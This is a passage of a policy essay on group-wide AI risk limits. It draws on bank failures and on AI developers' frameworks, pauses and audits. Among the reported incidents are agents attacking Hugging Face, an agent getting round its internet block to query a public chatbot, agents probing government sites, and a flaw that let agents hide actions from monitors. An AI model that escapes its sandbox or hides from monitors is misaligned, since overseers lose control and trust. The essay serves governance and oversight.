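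Permission systems and server logs can automatically supply some figures every day, such as the number of people using a version with reduced safeguards. Estimating probabilities takes experts' time, so quarterly updates would be enough, with an extra one whenever a unit gets a new model or connects its agents to more powerful tools. The group's risk staff then compare each unit's reports with records that the unit does not control. If a unit reports 10,000 agent-hours but its computing bill implies 14,000, somebody has to explain the difference.

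Crossing a hard limit is a breach. A missing report should also count as a breach, since otherwise a unit close to its limit would have a reason not to report. A breach should stay open until exposure falls below the original limit on the original measure, or until the board approves a change to the limit or the measure.

| Event | Who must hear | Deadline | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A unit passes 80% of its limit** | The unit's head and the group's risk staff | One day | No stop yet |
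| **A unit crosses a hard limit or misses a report** | The group's chief risk officer | Four hours | The unit's risk officer stops new access |
| **An agent reaches a system outside its task** | Duty officers in the unit and the group | Minutes | Either officer stops the run |
| **A flaw may affect several units** | The chief executive and the board | Same day | The group's duty officer suspends the model version wherever the group can |

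Monitors also raise false alarms. The group in the earlier example has 100,000 agent sessions and ten attempted harmful actions a day. If its monitor catches all ten but also flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and 10 of every 11 alerts are wrong. If every alert shut down a whole unit, managers would soon ignore the monitor. An alert could instead immediately stop only the flagged session, while a person decides whether to stop anything else.

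The duty officer should be able to stop a unit's work without anyone else's approval, but restarting it should require the agreement of someone outside the unit. If a partner holds its own copy of the weights, the duty officer can only call the partner and invoke the contract. A yearly rehearsal, timed from the first alert until the last unit confirms that it has stopped, would show whether that call works.

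### The three lines model

Banks usually divide these tasks among three groups of staff. The first is the business itself, which takes the risk and must manage it. The second is a separate risk function that sets limits and challenges the business. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board.

Jonas Schuett proposed the same arrangement for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The teams that build models and products would form the first line. He argued that this arrangement could expose gaps in a developer's risk management and give the board information that had not passed through the executives. He acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence of how well it works.

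In a group, each subsidiary has its own first line. The second line should report to the parent, for the same reason that the group should control the pay of a unit's safety officer. The parent also has to decide who does the second line's work at a partner it does not own. The parent's staff could check the partner's reports, but they would need audit rights.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

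JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit default swaps and similar contracts. In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the office had breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times from January through April 2012. The bank's systems reported the breaches to managers, who mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit.

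In January the office's value at risk exceeded its own limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. A few days later, the office switched to a new risk model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million even though the traders had not halved their positions.

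JPMorgan's own review found that staff ran the new model by manually copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake probably halved the volatility the model measured.

A different measure gave a much better warning. By early March it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figures as "garbage". The traders had meanwhile tripled the portfolio's net face value in three months, to $157 billion. They also understated their losses by choosing favourable prices. When the head of the office ordered them on March 23 to stop trading, the positions were too large to sell quickly without moving the market.

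The routine failed first in how it defined a breach, because managers could end one by changing the limit or the measure. An AI developer could run a new measure alongside the old one for several months and investigate any sudden fall in measured risk while activity stays the same.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, largely through swaps with banks. A bank paid Archegos any gain on a share and Archegos paid the bank any loss, so Archegos could bet on shares without buying them. Archegos also gave the bank a deposit, called margin, to cover losses it could not pay. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the margin from an average of about 20% of a position's value to 7.5%. The margin was fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of a position as prices rose.

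When prices fell in March 2021, Archegos defaulted, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's directors and wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

The bank measured its exposure to Archegos in two ways. The first was an estimate of the most it could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. This had a limit of $20 million but was just under $530 million by August 2020. The second was an estimate of the loss in a hypothetical market crash, which had a limit of $250 million but reached $828 million that July.

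Staff knew about both breaches and found reasons to tolerate them. They distrusted the first measure because the bank had changed the calculation in January. For the second, the business asked to replace a scenario called "Severe Equity Crash" with a milder one called "Bad Week". The risk function agreed, but even under the milder scenario the exposure was nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 risk managers raised both limits.

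The bank also moved the swaps from one British subsidiary, which it was winding down, to another that accepted larger losses of this kind. Archegos immediately exceeded the second subsidiary's $800 million limit too. According to Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff in the United States negotiated and monitored the swaps while British companies carried them on their books. Paul, Weiss concluded that this division did not appear to have stopped anyone from identifying the risk, so it does not convincingly explain the loss.

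It may have mattered more for escalation, which means reporting a breach to someone with the authority to act on it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a trade-press commentary, notes that American rules required the board or chief executive of such a unit to review quarterly risk reports. Nobody outside the bank knew who was responsible for those reports. The chief executive of both British subsidiaries was also the group's chief financial officer and sat on the committee that could have dealt with the breaches.

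Credit Suisse created a committee for cases like Archegos after it lost $214 million on another fund in March 2020 and its internal auditors studied what went wrong. The committee discussed Archegos that September but set no deadline for fixing the breaches, and did not discuss it again for nearly six months. On March 8, 2021, it decided to ask for another $250 million of margin if talks made no progress, although the rules that already governed Archegos's ordinary trades would have required $3 billion.

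Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid $2.4 billion of spare margin back to Archegos. Neither the head of the investment bank nor the group's chief risk officer could recall hearing about Archegos before March 24, two days before it defaulted. According to Fortune (2021), the bank's chief executive told reporters, "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated."

Credit Suisse had all three lines in place, but the head of the first line's risk unit had previously handled sales to Archegos, and an analyst in the second line warned his supervisor that that unit could not manage the risk. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units and committees that were supposed to watch for the risk, some of them parts of others. With so many people watching, each could assume that somebody else would act. Paul, Weiss thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank,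 but that the bank's staff had all the information they needed.

The bank later punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg. The recovered pay was just over 1% of the loss.

### Credit Suisse and Greensill

That same month, Credit Suisse was exposed in two places to another failing company, Greensill Capital, which paid companies' suppliers early and collected the money from the companies later. Credit Suisse's asset management arm sold clients funds that held Greensill's claims on those companies, and clients had about $10 billion in the funds when the bank froze them on March 1, 2021. The bank had also lent Greensill $140 million.

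The sum of the two amounts is not the bank's loss, because clients owned the funds. But both amounts depended on Greensill, and a list of exposures by company would have shown them together.

In this case, the routine failed at the independent check. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, concluded in 2023 that Credit Suisse had seriously breached its risk-management duties. When outsiders questioned the funds, the bank let the staff who ran the funds prepare the answers. Those staff asked Greensill's founder and passed on what he told them. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it asked a unit's sales team whether the unit's agents were safe and sent the reply to the board.

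### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times between July and September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks.

| When | What OpenAI halted | Which models | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July** | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Frontier models | Limited code execution fairly soon, the rest case by case |
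| **August 7** | Internal work that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra | Gradually; much was still on hold on August 18 |
| **By August 18** | Reinforcement learning for two weeks | Latest models intended for release | After the two weeks |
| **By August 18** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Future frontier models | August 28 |
| **September** | All training, evaluation and use with tools | Most capable models | October 1 |

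OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the July and August pauses and the monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards. Earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A subsidiary that had to pay for this computing power from its own budget would have a reason to monitor less, so a parent might pay for it centrally.

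Under the new rules, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the alert had the highest priority, stopping the run took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. The published rule gives the decision to three teams without naming one person, which may leave each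 team waiting for the others.

OpenAI then paused its other work on its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it did so hours after a separate disclosure on September 25. The 11 days in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* run from the day of the incident to October 1, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from their test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It did not resume training the model involved in the incident.

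It is much less clear how far the pauses extended beyond OpenAI's own laboratory. OpenAI's August 7 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), said the company would give outside testers "recommended security controls" for risky work, but did not say whether a tester that failed to meet them had to stop. OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause, but this does not show whether any customer lost access to a model.

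OpenAI's posts of August 7 and 18 do not mention subsidiaries or the companies that sell and install its models. Neither does its description of the September pause, as quoted in the press. OpenAI's announcement that work had resumed referred to "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes its research settings from those in which customers use released models. These statements suggest that the September pause mainly covered internal work, but they do not establish that affiliated units were exempt. For example, if engineers at OpenAI Deployment Company were using the paused models on OpenAI's research systems, the pause would have stopped that use even though OpenAI did not mention the company.

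In July, Anthropic halted only its cyber evaluations, including those run by Irregular, an outside company. Irregular warned OpenAI six days later, so another developer could have kept testing in a faulty environment in the meantime. A group therefore needs one deadline for stopping its own work and another for warning everyone who shares the danger.

### Reports from staff of affiliated units

An engineer at an installer may see a danger that no monitor detects, such as a manager who routinely dismisses alerts. An OpenAI director heard of Microsoft's unapproved tests in a hallway conversation, and a formal reporting channel would depend less on luck.

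California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting dangers to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors at least every quarter. The channel may not be open to an engineer who installs agents for a sister company, because that engineer has a different employer and a different job.

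The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and suppliers' workers. It generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. In 2021, the European Commission interpreted this to mean that each subsidiary of that size needs its own channel, even if the parent runs a central one, although medium-sized subsidiaries may share resources.

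Staff may know and trust the person who receives reports through a local channel. But local channels work badly when a report concerns the unit's own managers or a flaw that other units share. A developer could keep the local channels and also let staff of subsidiaries, partners and testers write directly to the group's internal auditors. Its contracts would have to forbid retaliation and exempt these reports from confidentiality clauses. Otherwise, a partner's engineer could lose their job or be sued for warning the developer.

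### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Because the audit doesn't have to cover affiliates, a developer could receive a clean report while a subsidiary was ignoring breaches. The developer could avoid this by hiring the auditor to examine every unit on its list.

A yearly audit is too slow to catch most breaches in time. JPMorgan's breaches multiplied within four months, and UBS's internal review of its mortgage positions came after the crisis had begun. An auditor is more useful for testing how the company handles breaches. The auditor can choose past breaches at random and trace who heard about each one, how long that took and whether the work stopped. If a unit has recorded no breaches, the auditor could plant a false one and check the response.

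METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An audit contract could require a second visit to verify them.

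## How AI developers' published policies measure up

Developers could write a group-wide limit into the frontier safety frameworks they already publish. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two: a voluntary policy on the most serious risks and a separate document for complying with laws such as California's SB 53. OpenAI's documents set no limit on total risk and do not mention its joint ventures, the companies it funds or the companies that resell its models. Anthropic comes closer because it has promised to report the combined risk from all its deployed models, although reporting that risk does not by itself limit it.

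### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy that tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a lower threshold for severe harm than OpenAI's voluntary policy does. The framework counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, while the voluntary policy covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage would therefore be severe under the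 framework but not under the voluntary policy. OpenAI would have to choose one definition before it could add up the risk from its units.

The legal framework names two companies: OpenAI OpCo LLC, which is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which supplies the models in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks there, and OpenAI presents major changes to those directors and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The framework does not mention the Deployment Company, OpenAI's installation business. Under the framework, OpenAI screens and trains contractors and "may" seek advice from outside testers, who have no duties of their own.

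An omission of this kind differs from an exclusion because the company could still apply its rules to a unit it has not mentioned. OpenAI's voluntary policy does contain an exclusion, since it applies to a new or changed deployment unless an existing Safeguards Report, which describes the safeguards and the remaining risk, already deals with the danger. Suppose such a report covers a model that business customers connect to their own software. If the Deployment Company installs the same model in the same way at 500 more businesses, the policy does not clearly require a new report, although the group's exposure has grown. Letting customers retrain the model or adding significant new features could require one.

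The legal framework also leaves out most internal use. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models used inside the company, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. It is unclear whether internal use includes the Deployment Company's engineers trying out an unreleased model on their own systems. Naming the Deployment Company in the framework would settle this.

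OpenAI's voluntary policy allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk. Under a group-wide limit, risk added by one unit reduces the risk that the others may add, whereas this clause can let OpenAI loosen its requirements in response to another developer's risk. That is reasonable when the other developer is a rival that OpenAI cannot influence. But the clause makes no exception for a developer that OpenAI has funded, so OpenAI could in principle relax its safeguards because of a risk that it helped to create.

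### A policy under revision

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting it.

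Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first Critical model. OpenAI says a suitably equipped Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. The announcement included a section on the safeguards such a model requires. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, shows no new *Preparedness Framework* between October 7 and November 9.

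OpenAI did not necessarily break its rule, which requires the company to specify safeguards but does not state where. OpenAI also described the earlier update as an expectation. The arrangement could still cause trouble with partners, because a reseller whose contract obliged it to follow the April 2025 text would find no Critical safeguards there. Contracts should refer to the developer's current standard, and the developer should send each new version to every unit the standard binds.

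OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of an activity. Its first guidelines concern whether to continue a training run, so they would do little to control a company that installs finished models.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

The total risk from AI depends on several developers, and none controls it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from this problem, which is much like the one inside a corporate group. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic would have paused development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from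 its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This argument is weaker inside a group. Anthropic has no authority over OpenAI's models, but it supplies the model that Ode installs and has contracts with the cloud companies that resell it. It can therefore make demands of Ode and the cloud companies that it could not make of a rival.

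The revised policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". They are the closest measure in either company's policies to a group-wide total. If three models each carry a small risk, one report can show their combined risk, which separate assessments might miss.

Anthropic uses the reports to explain whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks, but this doesn't set a limit on total risk. If a new model doubled the total risk and tripled the benefits, Anthropic could decide to release it. Under a fixed limit, it would first have to reduce risk elsewhere or ask its board to raise the limit. Outsiders may also struggle to see how much of the risk comes through partners, because Anthropic may redact sensitive details about organisations it works with. It could withhold their names and still publish one combined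 figure for cloud resellers and another for installers.

Some of Anthropic's plans concern only its own work. Once AI could do most AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. Ode's installations at banks and manufacturers are not AI development, so Anthropic would need other records for them.

Anthropic published its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and reduces several risks from its frontier models, including cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The framework also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

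The table compares three of these documents.

| | OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI: *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic: *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it applies to** | "any new or updated deployment" that might reach a threshold | Models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally" | Catastrophic risks from Anthropic's AI systems |
| **What it excludes** | Deployments whose risks "an existing Safeguards Report" addresses | Most internal use | Lesser harms, which other Anthropic policies address |
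| **Affiliated units** | Outside testers and "third-party suppliers" appear; joint ventures, funded companies and resellers not mentioned | Two OpenAI companies named; joint ventures, funded or acquired companies and resellers not mentioned | Recommended controls on insiders include "employees and contractors" |
| **Total risk** | No total; OpenAI judges each deployment | No total; OpenAI judges each model | Reports on risk "across all our deployed models" |
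| **Outside checks** | Tests by third parties "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" ask outside evaluators | External review of Risk Reports |

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Five other large American developers published frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and may have replaced them since. The main rules in those versions also applied to individual models. Google DeepMind wanted a safety case before it released a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. Microsoft required senior executives or their delegates to approve the deployment of a model with dangerous capabilities. Meta planned to stop developing a model whose risk was critical, and to hold back a high-risk one until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

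Amazon's framework provided for tests of the frontier models that Amazon itself develops. Claude is not one of them, although Amazon resells it and owns a large stake in its developer, Anthropic. Customers who use Claude through Amazon therefore depend on Anthropic's framework and on whatever the two companies have agreed.

xAI set some of its rules as numbers. In its framework of August 2025, it aimed for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. Suppose a model answers 4% of them. If people make 1,000 such requests, it answers 40. If new resellers bring the number to 100,000, it answers 4,000. The model passes the test both times, though the second case is far more dangerous.

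### What a rule for each model achieves

A rule that applies to each model also covers affiliated units for as long as they run the model under the developer's safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help design a virus, the model will also refuse customers of a subsidiary or a reseller, even if the developer has no votes in either company. If the developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release, none of its partners can sell it.

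A limit on the total would be a poor substitute for this, because a group could stay under it while one small unit ran an extremely dangerous model, provided the other units did very little. A developer therefore needs both kinds of rule.

The protection weakens when a unit can change the safeguards. A cloud company may run its own filters, and an installer may retrain the model or connect it to payment software. OpenAI's voluntary policy partly addresses this, since allowing retraining or releasing the weights can require a new assessment. But the developer can only assess changes it knows about, and a partner with its own copy of the weights could change the model without telling the developer.

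A rule that applies to each model separately can also miss growth in the number of users. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI first gave access to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, and planned to include every approved customer in the tier within weeks. The same day, it opened an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was rated High, to all Daybreak Red customers. Neither rating depends on how many people can use the model.

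OpenAI has good reasons to widen access. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Vetting also makes each customer less likely to misuse the model. A group-wide limit could allow wider access by counting everyone who can use either model and letting the board raise the limit when it judges the benefits worth the risk.

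Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI could account for some of this growth. Its assessors consider the "scale and probability of harm", and the company considers a model's distribution when choosing safeguards, so the assessors could estimate a model's use at every subsidiary and reseller before approving it. But if a group assessed each model separately, the combined risk from running several models could still exceed its limit.

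In the invented example below, the developer allows each model a 1.5% yearly chance of a severe incident and each unit a 1% chance. The whole group's limit is 2%.

| | Laboratory | Subsidiary | Reseller | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| **Model B** | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| **Total for the unit** | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Both models and all three units are within their limits, but the group is over its limit. If all six risks are independent, the exact chance of at least one incident is about 2.08%, which is still over the limit. Someone has to check the group total in the bottom right-hand corner, and OpenAI's two frameworks do not make anyone responsible for doing so.

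### Who can stop a unit

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision on releasing a model. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, but the chief executive can act without it, and the board can reverse the decision. If OpenAI refuses to release a model, no unit that needs its permission can use the model.

Stopping a unit that already has the model is harder. One possible safeguard OpenAI lists is blocking organisations that break its usage policies, so it could presumably cut off a reseller. Neither framework names the person who would decide this, or explains what happens if the unit holds its own copy of the weights. The *Preparedness Framework* also does not mention the safety board OpenAI set up with Microsoft.

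OpenAI also needs to hear about dangers at other companies. Under the legal framework, it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The list is not exhaustive, so a warning from a tester such as Irregular would presumably count. But the framework does not require testers or resellers to send warnings, so OpenAI would have to put that duty in their contracts.

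### Who checks

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

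OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The assessors could find a flaw that affects every unit, but they are unlikely to discover that an installer has been ignoring alerts.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The restriction on publishing what employees say would matter even more in a review of a subsidiary,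 where conversations with staff may be the best evidence of who gives the orders.

Anthropic gives some oversight to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Because these reports cover all deployed models, a reviewer could ask how much of the risk arises at Ode or at the cloud resellers, and the trust could make that question part of every review.

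### Independent ratings

Three organisations have compared many developers' safety policies, but none made the coverage of affiliated units a category of its own.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and independent experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The index has no grades for Microsoft or Amazon. The grades also cover much more than written policies, including how well companies handle present harms and how much information they share, so a good grade is weak evidence about any one clause in a framework.

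Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving its safety and governance as its models became more capable. xAI replied with what appeared to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies". Neither company addressed affiliated units in its response.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes twelve companies' policies side by side without scoring them. It covers the stages from testing a model to releasing it and compares when each company would halt. This makes it easy to see that many companies have adopted similar rules, but their policies could also all leave out the same thing.

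The most detailed assessment was *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, because even the best practice fell well short on many of the criteria.

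The researchers found that companies generally had not stated, in numbers, how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a figure, or a count used as a proxy for it, a board cannot divide a limit among the group's units or tell when the group has exceeded it. The researchers assessed the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and OpenAI published its legal framework.

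### Rules that developers have not published

Developers may have stricter rules than the public can see. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary policy already includes internal practices that go beyond the law, and companies may have others they have never described. Developers' contracts with resellers could contain caps on access, audit rights or a duty to stop on request.

An internal rule is easier to abandon than a published one, because a company can change it without telling anyone, while California can hold a large developer to the framework it publishes. Developers also have a legal reason not to say publicly that they supervise their subsidiaries, because under English law such a claim may create a duty to people the subsidiaries harm.

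A developer could answer the main questions without publishing its contracts by listing the kinds of company its limit covers, naming the officer who can suspend companies of each kind, and saying whether any ceiling applies to all of them together. If it did not want to promise control over a reseller, it could say that it counts the reseller's risk but cannot order the reseller to stop.
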